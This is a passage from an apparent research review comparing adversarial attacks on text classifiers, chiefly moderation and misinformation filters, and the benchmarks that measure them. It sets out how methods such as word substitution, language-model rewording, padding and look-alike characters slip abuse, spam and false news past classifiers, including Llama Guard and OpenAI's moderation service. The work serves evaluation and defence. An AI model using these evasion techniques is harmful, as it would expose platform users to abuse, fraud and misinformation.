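Other recent work has aimed for higher success rates, with little regard for the number of queries. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends an attack that uses a masked language model to suggest words and beam search to combine them. The attack needs the classifier's scores. At each step, it keeps between 10 and 60 partly altered texts, depending on the task, and tries many replacements in each. It can also delete a word or leave it alone. Once it has found enough texts that change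 the classifier's verdict, usually ten, it chooses the one that an automatic measure rates closest in meaning to the original.

Fazla and colleagues tested it on classifiers of misinformation. The table shows results against BERT for two of the five tasks.

| Attack | Propaganda sentences: success | Queries | News articles: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 36% | 27 | 29% | 396 |
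| BERT-Attack | 70% | 80 | 96% | 648 |
| BeamAttack | 98% | 1,373 | 100% | 4,328 |

On the propaganda sentences, which average 22 words, BeamAttack succeeded 98% of the time and BERT-Attack 70%, but BeamAttack used 17 times as many queries. Both differences were larger against a version of RoBERTa trained on adversarial samples, where BERT-Attack succeeded 32% of the time with 118 queries and BeamAttack 97% of the time with 10,287. BeamAttack averaged between about 500 and 15,500 queries per text, depending on the task and classifier. Fazla and colleagues give its overall success rate as more than 99% in their summary but 97.16% in their analysis.

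Human judges, however, found that only 7% of the altered texts they checked preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. In one example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The judges saw only texts from the fact-checking task, nearly all from attacks on the hardened RoBERTa, so the 7% may not apply to other tasks or classifiers. Within that task, BeamAttack succeeded on practically every text, so counting only texts that preserved the original meaning would lower its success rate from about 100% to about 7%.

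Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model is part of the problem, because it suggests words that fit the sentence regardless of the original word's meaning. The search then favours whichever suggestion moves the score most, which makes the problem worse. Widening the search helped little. In a test on 30 propaganda sentences, keeping 100 texts at each step instead of 10 increased the queries per text from 531 to 16,500 but raised the automatic measure of meaning only from 0.58 to 0.63.

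### Rewriting with a language model

Przybyła and colleagues allowed their attack, TREPAT, only 50 queries per text. It uses a large language model to reword short passages, on the theory that such models are good at changing wording while keeping the meaning. The simple version uses each rewording as it is. The full version splits a rewording into separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in" and "discontent" to "unease", and uses beam search to find a combination that changes the classifier's decision. This version tends to alter less of the text but takes more queries.

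The most effective instructions asked for a change of style. Informal rewording worked best on news and encyclopedia text, while formal rewording worked best on Twitter threads. The table shows the share of texts for which each attack changed BERT's classification within 50 queries.

| Attack | Propaganda sentences | Factual claims | Twitter threads | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 35% | 31% | 5% | 0% |
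| BERT-Attack with words in random order | 35% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| BeamAttack, reduced settings | 24% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| TREPAT, simple | 56% | 64% | 17% | 30% |
| TREPAT, full | 39% | 44% | 14% | 19% |

BERT-Attack failed on every news article because it ran out of queries before it had finished ranking the words. Skipping the ranking and choosing words at random, as ROCKET does, raised its success rate to 11%. On factual claims, which are much shorter, the ranking was worth the queries it used. Measured by BODEGA, a score that combines success and similarity, BeamAttack overtook TREPAT only when Przybyła and colleagues raised the limit to 250 queries.

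Two annotators compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack for each test. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. They were more divided over which sounded more natural, choosing the competitor's 60% of the time for factual claims. Like the ratings of human misspellings, these comparisons don't show how many texts kept their meaning.

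TREPAT still needs the classifier's scores. Przybyła and colleagues chose this so that platforms could use the tool to test their own filters, but ordinary users couldn't easily use it to attack those filters. The protection is limited, because someone who sees only the classifier's decisions could ask a language model for several rewordings and submit them one by one.

Przybyła and colleagues found that the models often replaced crude or toxic language with euphemisms. This would take the insult out of an abusive message, so the attack would probably suit a person spreading false news better than an abuser.

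## What must a collection of security datasets contain?

Researchers first tested most of the attacks described so far on classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative, which someone reviewing a film has no reason to trick. Chen and colleagues surveyed 11 papers that introduced attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and SememePSO. All 11 used film or business reviews, and nine used natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Only three included a task in which somebody might want to evade the classifier, which was fake news detection in two papers and hate speech detection in the third.

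The choice of data can affect how well an attack seems to work. A reviewer usually spreads an opinion over many words, so an attack can change a few of them and leave the opinion intact. In an insult, the word that triggers the classifier is often the one the attacker most needs to keep. An attack's success on reviews is therefore only weak evidence that it would work against a moderation system.

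In their 2023 follow-up, Chen and colleagues returned to film reviews and news topics, alongside toxic Wikipedia comments. The follow-up measures how models cope with all kinds of unusual text, including ordinary users' typos. They classify such tests as evaluation rather than security, so their choice of datasets is less inconsistent than it looks.

### The ten datasets in Advbench

To fill the gap, Chen and colleagues released Advbench, a collection of ten existing datasets that they cleaned and reduced to two labels each. The datasets cover five tasks: misinformation (their term for unreliable news), disinformation (their term for fake product reviews), toxicity, spam and sensitive information. Advbench is unrelated to AdvBench, a 2023 list of harmful prompts for testing chatbots.

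| Task | Dataset | Texts with the malicious label | Texts with the harmless label | Total texts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN | Satire from The Onion, hoaxes from American News, propaganda from the Activist Report | Articles from Gigaword News | 51,640 | 79% |
| Misinformation | SATNews | Articles from 14 openly satirical websites | Articles from major outlets and Google News | 182,898 | 9% |
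| Disinformation | Amazon-LB | Unverified reviews of luxury beauty products | Verified reviews of the same category | 26,511 | 49% |
| Disinformation | CGFake | Computer-generated product reviews | Product reviews presumably written by customers | 40,420 | 50% |
| Toxicity | HSOL | Tweets containing hate speech or offensive language | Other tweets from the same search | 24,783 | 83% |
| Toxicity | Jigsaw2018 | Toxic Wikipedia comments | Other Wikipedia comments | 223,538 | 10% |
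| Spam | Enron | Spam from several collections | Email of Enron employees | 25,692 | 46% |
| Spam | SpamAssassin | Spam | Legitimate email | 7,540 | 28% |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | Enron text marked as sensitive | Other Enron text | 127,953 | 24% |
| Sensitive information | FAS | Enron text on accounting standards marked as sensitive | Other Enron text | 76,742 | 31% |

The totals combine training and test data. Chen and colleagues also released versions with roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless texts, and their version of HSOL has 8,326 tweets. They describe the full HSOL as having more than 200,000 tweets, but their statistics add up to the 24,783 in the table. Average length ranges from 14 words in HSOL to 703 in SATNews, so an attack that ranks every word needs about 50 times as many queries to rank the words in an average SATNews text as in an average HSOL tweet.

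### Do the labels measure the threat?

Advbench is a clear improvement on film reviews, but several of its labels are rough proxies for the behaviour a platform wants to stop.

Satire is a poor stand-in for misinformation. The sites in SATNews declare that they publish satire, and their writers want readers to get the joke, whereas a person who invents a story about a stolen election wants readers to believe it. Chen and colleagues define the harmful content in this task as "exaggerated and satirical contents", which describes their data better than it describes misinformation. An attack could preserve everything in that definition and still produce a story that nobody would believe.

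The news labels are also assigned by outlet rather than by individual claim. All the trusted articles in LUN come from Gigaword News, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the habits of a few publishers without learning to tell true claims from false ones. Chen and colleagues pooled LUN's original training and test sets and split them again, so articles from the same outlet can appear in both new sets.

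For news, ROCKET puts five copies of "reuters" before the article and 30 after it. A news agency's name has no bearing on whether an article is true, so adding it can help an attacker only if the classifier has learned to associate it with trusted sources. However, ROCKET changed few verdicts on news, so the classifier can't have depended on the word alone. It may have relied on other marks of the publisher, such as house style, or on real differences in content. Training on some outlets and testing on others would help show which.

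The Enron spam data has a similar problem because the legitimate messages in its six parts come from the mailboxes of individual Enron users, while the spam comes from elsewhere. BERT labelled 99.7% of the test emails correctly, but some of that accuracy may come from recognizing messages about an energy company's business, which a filter for the general public couldn't rely on.

Whether a review is marked "verified" is an unreliable sign of whether it is fake. A customer who bought a face cream in a shop may leave an honest but unverified review on Amazon, and a seller can pay someone to buy the cream there and post a verified review praising it. CGFake has more reliable labels, since its creators knew which reviews a computer had written. But researchers generated those reviews, not sellers trying to get past a filter, and they used technology from 2022 or earlier.

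The toxicity labels are closer to the threat because people judged the content itself. But HSOL is an unrepresentative sample of Twitter. Its creators found the tweets by searching for words from a crowd-sourced list of hate speech terms (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024, *TaeBench*), which probably explains why 83% of the tweets are labelled malicious, a share no ordinary forum would have.

All four email datasets are old. Enron collapsed in 2001, and the spam in the Enron dataset dates from 2006 at the latest. Spammers of that period did try to evade filters, so their messages are real adversarial text, but they faced only the simple filters that Lowd and Meek attacked. Chen and colleagues also removed subject lines and addresses, so a test on this data can't include the sender checks that caught most of the 2026 loan campaign. The sensitive-information datasets also come from Enron emails,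 and their labels come from a 2010 exercise in searching documents for legal cases. Nothing suggests that the employees who wrote those emails were trying to get secrets past a filter.

### BODEGA and its combined score

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors. Researchers tested BeamAttack and TREPAT on its tasks.

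| Task | What counts as non-credible | Training texts | Texts to attack | Non-credible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | The article comes from a hyperpartisan source | 60,235 | 400 | 50% |
| Propaganda | The sentence uses a propaganda technique | 12,675 | 416 | 29% |
| Fact checking | Wikipedia evidence refutes the claim | 172,763 | 405 | 51% |
| Rumours | The Twitter thread starts from an unreliable source | 8,694 | 415 | 33% |

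These labels are proxies too. Journalists rated whole news sources, so this task shares LUN's weakness. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that propaganda needn't be false and that some rumours turn out to be true. The fact-checking labels do concern truth, but people wrote the claims for a competition, and a claim such as "David Bowie sold records only in Jamaica" is unlikely to feature in a real misinformation campaign.

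BODEGA's main innovation is its score. Instead of setting a minimum similarity, Przybyła and colleagues multiply three quantities for each text:

BODEGA score = success × meaning score × character score.

Success is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. The meaning score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to estimate how similar two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 to 1. The character score depends on the edit distance:

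character score = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text.

An attack's score is the average over all texts, including failures. On propaganda sentences, for example, BERT-Attack changed 72% of verdicts, and its successful texts averaged 0.69 for meaning and 0.91 for characters. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.45, but the reported score is 0.46 because the benchmark multiplies the values for each text before averaging.

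The character score would make ROCKET's padding almost worthless. "That idiot should stop posting." has 31 characters. With ROCKET's 180 copies of "peace", which add 1,080 characters, it has 1,111. The character score is

1 − 1,080/1,111 = 31/1,111 ≈ 0.028.

Padding a short message with 180 words gives a BODEGA score of only 0.028, even if the insult gets past the classifier and the meaning score is a perfect 1. Padding lowers the score less for longer messages, and a message of 1,080 characters would score 0.5 with the same 180 words. Changing "idiot" to "idoit" gives a character score of 0.94, and changing it to "saint" gives 0.90, so only the meaning score can penalize an edit that removes the insult.

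Advbench treats edit distance as a secondary goal, so it can count the same padded insult as a full success. This suits an attacker sending abuse, while BODEGA's choice better suits one spreading false news.

### What BODEGA found

Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four victim models: a small neural network, BERT, and two sizes of Google's Gemma language model. BERT-Attack had the highest average score across the victims on three of the four tasks, from 0.25 on rumours to 0.57 on fact checking. An attack based on a genetic algorithm scored slightly higher on propaganda sentences (0.49 against 0.46), but needed 887 queries per sentence where BERT-Attack needed 76. DeepWordBug's texts stayed closest to the originals, but it changed only 19% to 33% of verdicts, depending on the task.

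Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and larger models are often more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. On fact checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT, although Gemma was the more accurate classifier. On rumours and propaganda, the larger Gemma was only slightly more vulnerable than BERT. On news articles it was much less vulnerable, with a best attack score of 0.31, compared with 0.57 for BERT. These figures are for attacks on non-credible texts only.

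Przybyła and colleagues also read 80 texts that BERT-Attack had altered to attack the small network, taking the 20 highest-scoring texts from each task. They judged that 82.5% were still usable because the meaning survived or the changes were minor. Since these were the best-scoring texts, the share among all successful attacks is probably lower. Eight of the 20 rumours had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply.

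*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest that tested the score more harshly. Six teams attacked classifiers on BODEGA's four tasks and on a new set of tweets about COVID-19. People checked 100 successful texts from each team, all from attacks on a fact-checking version of RoBERTa that the organizers had trained to resist attacks. The table covers only that part of the contest. Its last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of texts that kept their meaning.

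| Team | Main edits | Success | BODEGA score | Kept the meaning | Success with the meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners (BeamAttack) | Replaced words | 100% | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | Replaced words | 100% | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters and split words | 100% | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 100% | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters and replaced words | 68% | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
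| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores got the lowest ratings from human judges. BLEURT was too lenient. It gave OpenFact's texts an average meaning score of 0.82, close to the 0.89 it gave SINAI's, although people thought that only 11% of OpenFact's texts had kept their meaning, compared with 99% of SINAI's. When both success and human judgement count, the three teams that edited characters score far higher than the others.

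This supports Chen and colleagues' case for simple edits, with some reservations. Word replacement is especially difficult in fact checking, because changing one name or date changes the claim. The annotators agreed only moderately before a third person settled disputes. Przybyła and colleagues also point out that readers may distrust a message with strangely shaped letters, an effect their test didn't measure. The edits were simple, but the teams used the classifiers' scores to decide where to put them.

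### Filtering out failed disguises

TaeBench approaches validity differently, by trying to remove bad attacks before anyone uses them. Zhu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services ran 25 versions of existing attacks, including DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS and TextFooler, on toxic comments from Jigsaw's Wikipedia data and on the tweets called HSOL in Advbench. Each altered text had to fool one of three toxicity classifiers the researchers had trained for the purpose.

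The attacks produced 936,742 texts, many of them useless. For example, one attack changed "incompetent idiots running Seattle" to "capable geeks running Seattle". Zhu and colleagues then applied four filters and had people judge 200 texts from each stage.

| Stage | Texts left | Rejected at this stage | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attacks | 936,742 | – | 88.5% | 79.6% |
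| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 49.3% | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After a grammar checker | 425,048 | 10.6% | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After a model that judges naturalness | 401,782 | 5.5% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| After two models that judge toxicity | 264,672 | 34.1% | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The pipeline discards 72% of the texts, but most of those were duplicates. Human ratings suggest that the last filter rejected too many texts. It removed 34% of the texts, although people considered only 12% non-toxic. Based on the ratings before and after this filter, about 104,000 of the 137,000 rejected texts were toxic, though this is a rough estimate from small samples. The filter keeps a text only if both models recognize it as toxic, so it discards toxic texts that are disguised well enough to fool either model. TaeBench may therefore lack some of the best attacks.

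The definition of "natural" is also a problem, because annotators had to consider whether the author seemed to have "replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning", which real abusers do. The naturalness filter rejected 32% of the altered tweets that reached it but only 2% of the texts from the largest group of altered Wikipedia comments. The attacks may have damaged tweets more, or the filter may have been stricter with informal writing.

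Zhu and colleagues then submitted the remaining texts to moderation systems that the attacks had never queried. The table shows the share of toxic texts each system missed.

| System | Original Wikipedia comments | Altered Wikipedia comments | Original tweets | Altered tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
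| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |

A fourth system, NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5, missed 8.9% of the altered comments and 7.3% of the altered tweets. Zhu and colleagues call the miss rates for altered texts attack success rates, but these include texts that a system would have missed without the edits. OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer altered Wikipedia comments than originals, so its 21.7% attack success rate is not evidence that the edits worked. The comparison is inexact because the altered set contains only texts that passed the filters.

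An expanded version, TaeBench+, also contains harmless texts altered to look toxic. These can expose a defence that flags text as abuse just because it is oddly written. After Zhu and colleagues trained a small classifier on TaeBench, it missed 15% of altered toxic comments, down from 75%, but wrongly flagged 75% of altered harmless comments, up from 56%.

### Texts from people who were really evading a filter

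The texts that most closely match the threat come from Chinese platforms. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,002 texts from shopping, social media and local-service sites, each of which got past the platform's moderation until a user reported it. They cover advertising that lures users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. The tricks include words that sound like the intended ones, split characters, inserted symbols and coded expressions. Two professional moderators independently recorded each text's category, original meaning and trick, and a third checked the result. Longtao Huang of Alibaba worked on both this dataset and Advbench.

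EvoHarmBench creates new evasions as well as replaying old ones. It sorts the texts into 229 groups with similar content and tricks. For each group, a language model writes a strategy for rewriting the texts, tests it on a moderation system, and revises it after examining the failures, for 12 rounds. A rewritten text counts as a success only if the system lets it through and its harmful meaning scores at least 0.5 for recognizability. Unlike BODEGA's score, this measure doesn't separately penalize changing many characters.

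The same language model writes the strategies, rewrites the texts and judges whether the meaning survives, so its judgements might be biased towards its own rewrites. Jian and colleagues compared its judgements with people's on a sample of texts that had passed moderation. People agreed with 83.8% of the successes the model reported, and in most disagreements the model had underestimated the harm.

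Outside researchers may have trouble checking this. Jian and colleagues promise in their summary to release the full data, but their ethics statement says they will withhold the raw samples and control access to the software. Publishing thousands of successful evasions would help attackers as well as defenders.

Other recent collections also concentrate on evasion. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains evasive text and images from Chinese online shopping. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) describes an in-house benchmark with the same five categories as EvoHarmBench. Part of it is fixed, and an automated process fills the rest with recent and newly altered texts, so that a model can't do well just by memorizing old tricks.

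### Requirements for a fair comparison

The flaws of these collections suggest what a fair comparison of rule-based and search-based attacks needs. None of the four main collections has everything.

| Requirement | Advbench | BODEGA | TaeBench | EvoHarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current text from real evaders | Only old spam | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks on malicious texts only | Not required | Optional | Yes | Yes |
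| People check validity | Samples from two of five tasks | A small sample, and one task in the contest | 200 texts per stage | A sample |
| Limit on queries | Tested on three datasets | None | Attacks prepared in advance | 12 rounds |
| Harmless texts in a realistic proportion | From 17% to 91% harmless | From 49% to 71% harmless | A small harmless set in TaeBench+ | None |
| Languages | English | English | English | Chinese |
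| Victims in the main tests | 1 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

The collection needs current text because attackers and filters respond to each other. A fixed collection will gradually become a record of old tricks, as Advbench's email already has. It therefore needs dated texts and regular additions.

Attacks should start only from malicious texts that the classifier catches, since an attacker gains nothing by getting a harmless message blocked. In BODEGA, starting only from malicious texts instead of any text raised the best score against BERT from 0.20 to 0.39 for rumours and lowered it from 0.53 to 0.41 for fact checking.

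People need to check whether each attack text is valid, meaning that it still conveys what the attacker wants to convey, and the comparison should count only attacks that pass. In the 2023 follow-up, Chen and colleagues found that only 20% of texts from a synonym attack, 25.5% from an attack that uses a language model and 31.5% from a typo attack were valid.

Query limits should reflect what a platform would tolerate, like the 50 queries per text that Przybyła and colleagues allowed TREPAT. Because platforms vary and different attacks do best at different limits, a good test would report success at several limits, such as one query and ten. It would also state how many queries the attacker used in advance, for example to choose ROCKET's distractor words and the number of copies.

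The proportion of harmless texts affects how a platform sets its threshold. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of abusive messages and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. If half of 10,000 messages are abusive, it rejects 5,000 messages, 95% of them abusive. If only 100 are abusive, it rejects 95 of those and 495 harmless ones, so 84% of its rejections are mistakes. A forum with so few abusive messages would probably raise its threshold to reject fewer harmless ones. The score of the insult that received 0.94 would then need to fall only slightly for it to get through, so testing with a threshold suited to balanced data could make attacks look harder than they are.

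The collection must cover several languages because the available tricks depend on the writing system. Chinese users replace characters with others that sound the same, which has no exact equivalent in English. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) tests three toxicity classifiers on Korean texts in both plain and disguised form, which is useful for measuring the effect of the disguise. *CEAID* (2025) reports that look-alike characters were especially good at hiding machine-written text from detectors in tests on news articles in 11 languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that methods for detecting toxicity across languages remain less mature than those for English, so English results may understate the risk in other languages.

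Finally, a comparison needs several victim models. Chen and colleagues attacked only BERT, a limitation they attribute to the resources needed to run ten datasets. In the 2024 contest, SINAI's look-alike characters changed 97% of BERT's fact-checking verdicts but only 50% of the hardened RoBERTa's, while OpenFact's word replacements succeeded practically every time against both. A test on BERT alone would have made the two attacks look almost equally successful.

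## Which attacks work better when the attacker sees only pass or reject?

Chen and colleagues compared ROCKET with five search-based attacks on all ten Advbench datasets, giving every attack only the classifier's pass or reject decisions. ROCKET and BERT-Attack fooled the classifier about equally often, but ROCKET needed far fewer queries. In the two tasks where people checked the altered texts, ROCKET also preserved the message much more often. It is less clear how far the result extends, because parts of the set-up favoured ROCKET.

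### The experiment

The victim model was BERT-base, trained on each dataset in turn. Its accuracy on unaltered texts ranged from 92.1% on Amazon-LB to 99.7% on Enron. The older attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, SememePSO and DeepWordBug. Chen and colleagues ran DeepWordBug twice, with its "power" set to 5 and to 25. The higher setting makes heavier edits, with an average edit distance of 19 on HSOL tweets, compared with 9 at the lower setting.

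All five older attacks normally use the classifier's scores to find the words that affect its decision. Without scores, they often have almost nothing to guide their choice of words, particularly when a message contains more than one insult.

### Success and queries

The table shows attack success rates in percent, with the datasets ordered by average text length. The lengths are for the balanced versions, before Chen and colleagues cut every text to 480 words.

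| Dataset | Words | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | SememePSO | DeepWordBug (5) | DeepWordBug (25) | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL (toxicity) | 14 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 56.8 | 66.9 | 56.4 | **85.4** | 72.4 |
| EDENCE (sensitive information) | 22 | 23.9 | 46.0 | **90.3** | 79.6 | 22.9 | 79.9 | 84.5 |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 29 | 17.4 | 36.5 | **92.4** | 61.4 | 40.8 | 77.6 | 82.0 |
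| Jigsaw2018 (toxicity) | 58 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 40.4 | 51.9 | 35.9 | 57.6 | **64.2** |
| CGFake (fake reviews) | 67 | 18.2 | 69.0 | 94.6 | 67.2 | 41.7 | 68.8 | **97.2** |
| Amazon-LB (fake reviews) | 100 | 9.0 | 18.8 | **43.0** | 23.8 | 9.3 | 12.4 | 38.7 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 309 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **2.2** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Enron (spam) | 312 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **6.5** |
| LUN (news) | 499 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **7.2** |
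| SATNews (news) | 647 | 2.9 | 1.2 | **30.6** | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Average | | 9.5 | 20.3 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 21.0 | 38.4 | 45.8 |

ROCKET has the highest success rate on four datasets, BERT-Attack on five and DeepWordBug on one. ROCKET's lead on LUN is only 0.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues don't report how many texts they attacked, but even with 1,000 texts a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Averaged over the ten datasets, ROCKET and BERT-Attack have nearly the same success rate.

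Attacks rarely succeed on spam, where the best result is ROCKET's 6.5% on Enron. Chen and colleagues blame the lack of scores and the distinctive features of these tasks, which the classifier recognizes with very high accuracy. Length may matter too. The best attack succeeds on at least 43% of texts in each of the six datasets that average 100 words or fewer, but on at most 30.6% in the four with longer texts. A long text usually contains many signs of its category, so an attacker may have to change a lot of it before the classifier's decision changes, and gets no sign of progress until then. However, the long texts are all spam or news, so these results don't separate the effect of length from that of the task.

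The next table gives the average number of queries per text. DeepWordBug's two settings differ by less than one query on every dataset, so they share a column.

| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | SememePSO | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 78 | 107 | 139 | 233 | 22 | **19** |
| EDENCE | 95 | 130 | 141 | 231 | 27 | **21** |
| FAS | 131 | 177 | 306 | 507 | **40** | 53 |
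| Jigsaw2018 | 202 | 269 | 451 | 539 | **46** | 79 |
| CGFake | 360 | 490 | 401 | 689 | 75 | **37** |
| Amazon-LB | 740 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 1,628 | **162** | 219 |
| SpamAssassin | 962 | 1,309 | 4,336 | 1,946 | 264 | **60** |
| Enron | 682 | 929 | 2,955 | 1,725 | 182 | **57** |
| LUN | 1,294 | 1,707 | 3,967 | 2,021 | **287** | 300 |
| SATNews | 1,889 | 2,565 | 5,102 | 2,217 | 431 | **324** |

ROCKET needs the fewest queries on six datasets, and DeepWordBug does on the other four. BERT-Attack, whose success rate is closest to ROCKET's, uses 6 to 72 times as many queries, depending on the dataset.

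These average query counts evidently include failed attacks, since DeepWordBug has one for Enron even though it never succeeded there. An attack can therefore look efficient because it stops early. This probably explains ROCKET's low counts on spam, where Chen and colleagues capped it at 30 modifications per text, compared with 100 or 180 on the other tasks.

Queries per success, the average number of queries divided by the success rate, is a more useful measure for an attacker with many messages to send. On HSOL, ROCKET and the stronger DeepWordBug both need about 25 queries for each tweet that gets through, while BERT-Attack needs 245. On Enron, ROCKET needs about 880 and BERT-Attack more than 200,000. ROCKET needs the fewest queries per success on seven datasets and DeepWordBug on three, though the difference between them on HSOL is negligible.

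DeepWordBug could probably use fewer queries, since most of them go toward ranking words by importance, and that ranking is of little use without scores. An attacker who sees only pass or reject might do better to misspell words at random.

### How many of the altered texts still carry the message?

Chen and colleagues had people judge the validity of altered texts in two tasks, toxicity and fake reviews. For each attack and task, they sampled 100 pairs of original and altered texts from the task's two datasets. Three annotators rated each pair:

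- 2 if the harmful meaning survived perfectly
- 1 if the altered text was ambiguous but might still carry some of that meaning
- 0 if none of it survived.

Each text's score was decided by a vote among the three annotators, and the attack's score was the average over 100 texts. Chen and colleagues don't say what they did if all three disagreed, or how often the annotators agreed.

A rough way to combine success with validity is to treat half the validity score as the share of successful texts that are usable:

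usable success ≈ success rate × validity score / 2.

For ROCKET on HSOL, this gives 72.4% × 1.98/2, or about 72%. The last four columns of the table show the results of the same calculation for every attack.

| Attack | Validity, toxicity | Validity, fake reviews | HSOL | Jigsaw2018 | CGFake | Amazon-LB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.87 | 1.71 | 5% | 5% | 16% | 8% |
| PWWS | 0.94 | 1.27 | 5% | 9% | 44% | 12% |
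| BERT-Attack | 0.35 | 0.45 | 10% | 7% | 21% | 10% |
| SememePSO | 0.69 | 1.56 | 23% | 18% | 52% | 19% |
| DeepWordBug (5) | 1.45 | 2.00 | 41% | 26% | 42% | 9% |
| DeepWordBug (25) | 1.03 | 2.00 | 44% | 30% | 69% | 12% |
| ROCKET | 1.98 | 1.78 | 72% | 64% | 87% | 34% |

ROCKET now leads on all four datasets. BERT-Attack drops from 57% to 10% on HSOL because most of its altered tweets are no longer abusive. The stronger DeepWordBug loses its lead there because 19 character edits can make a 14-word tweet hard to read. ROCKET makes only a few spelling edits, so the insult stays readable.

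The calculation is rough, partly because each validity score is an average over two datasets. Heavy misspelling may damage short HSOL tweets more than the longer Wikipedia comments in Jigsaw2018, so DeepWordBug's validity could be below its average on HSOL and above it on Jigsaw2018.

Second, the average score can't be read as the share of usable texts, because different mixes of scores can give the same average. DeepWordBug's average of 1.03 could mean that about half its texts were perfect and the rest useless, or that nearly all were ambiguous. If an attacker needs a score of 2, between 3% and 51.5% of DeepWordBug's texts are good enough, which gives a usable success rate on HSOL of between 3% and 44%. If a score of 1 is good enough, the range is 44% to 85%. ROCKET's rate is 71% or 72% either way, because almost all its texts scored 2, and BERT-Attack's can't exceed 20%. So ROCKET beats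 BERT-Attack on toxic text whichever score is required, but DeepWordBug might beat ROCKET if a score of 1 is enough.

No one rated validity for the other three tasks, where BERT-Attack had four of its five wins. Its results on sensitive information are particularly doubtful, since someone leaking information needs the names and figures to stay intact. *Q-FAKER* gives an example in which BERT-Attack changed the surname "frevert" to "frucg" in an EDENCE text.

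*HateBench* (2025), a benchmark for hate speech detectors, reports more favorable results for search-based attacks. Its annotators checked whether altered versions of 30 hateful texts were still hateful and still targeted the same group. Excluding one attack that paraphrases whole texts, between 71.4% and 100% of the versions met both conditions, depending on the attack. Word-level attacks mostly did better than the others, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found for toxicity.

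The two tests differ in ways that could explain this. A text can remain hateful towards the same group after losing its original insult, so *HateBench*'s standard is easier to meet. Its texts also came from language models rather than Twitter or Wikipedia. An attack that can use scores can often stop after a few well-chosen substitutions, but without them it may replace many words before the verdict changes. Removing the scores may therefore partly explain BERT-Attack's low validity in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

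### What happens when queries are limited?

Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on Amazon-LB, HSOL and EDENCE with a limit on queries. They report that ROCKET did better than the other attacks when queries were scarce, though they chart the success rates without giving the numbers. ROCKET's design would suggest this result, because its first submission already contains all the padding, while the other attacks typically have to rank the words before changing any.

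*Q-FAKER* confirms that the older attacks do badly under a tight query limit. It tested them on 1,000 texts from each of eight Advbench datasets, excluding news, and allowed ten queries per text. TextFooler and PWWS succeeded on at most 0.2% of the texts in any dataset. DeepWordBug did best on the toxicity datasets, with 7.1% on HSOL and 8.1% on Jigsaw2018. Ranking the words of an average HSOL tweet takes 14 queries, so the attacks usually run out of queries before the search begins. DeepWordBug's successes probably came from very short texts.

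The attack that *Q-FAKER* introduces gets a single attempt. It keeps the first half of the text and has a language model write a new ending, guided by the gradients of a substitute classifier. It fooled BERT on 54.6% of EDENCE texts and 43.3% of FAS texts, but on only 5.1% of SpamAssassin emails and 0.7% of Enron emails. ROCKET had success rates over 80% on EDENCE and FAS, but it averaged 21 queries on EDENCE and 53 on FAS.

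A new ending can remove information that a leaker wants to send. In one example, *Q-FAKER* replaced "enrons office of the chairman" with "the same enrons group", which removed the detail of where the two people worked. Four evaluators gave its FAS texts an average score of 3.84 out of 5 for preserving meaning. This suggests that the general meaning usually survives, but it doesn't show whether exact facts do.

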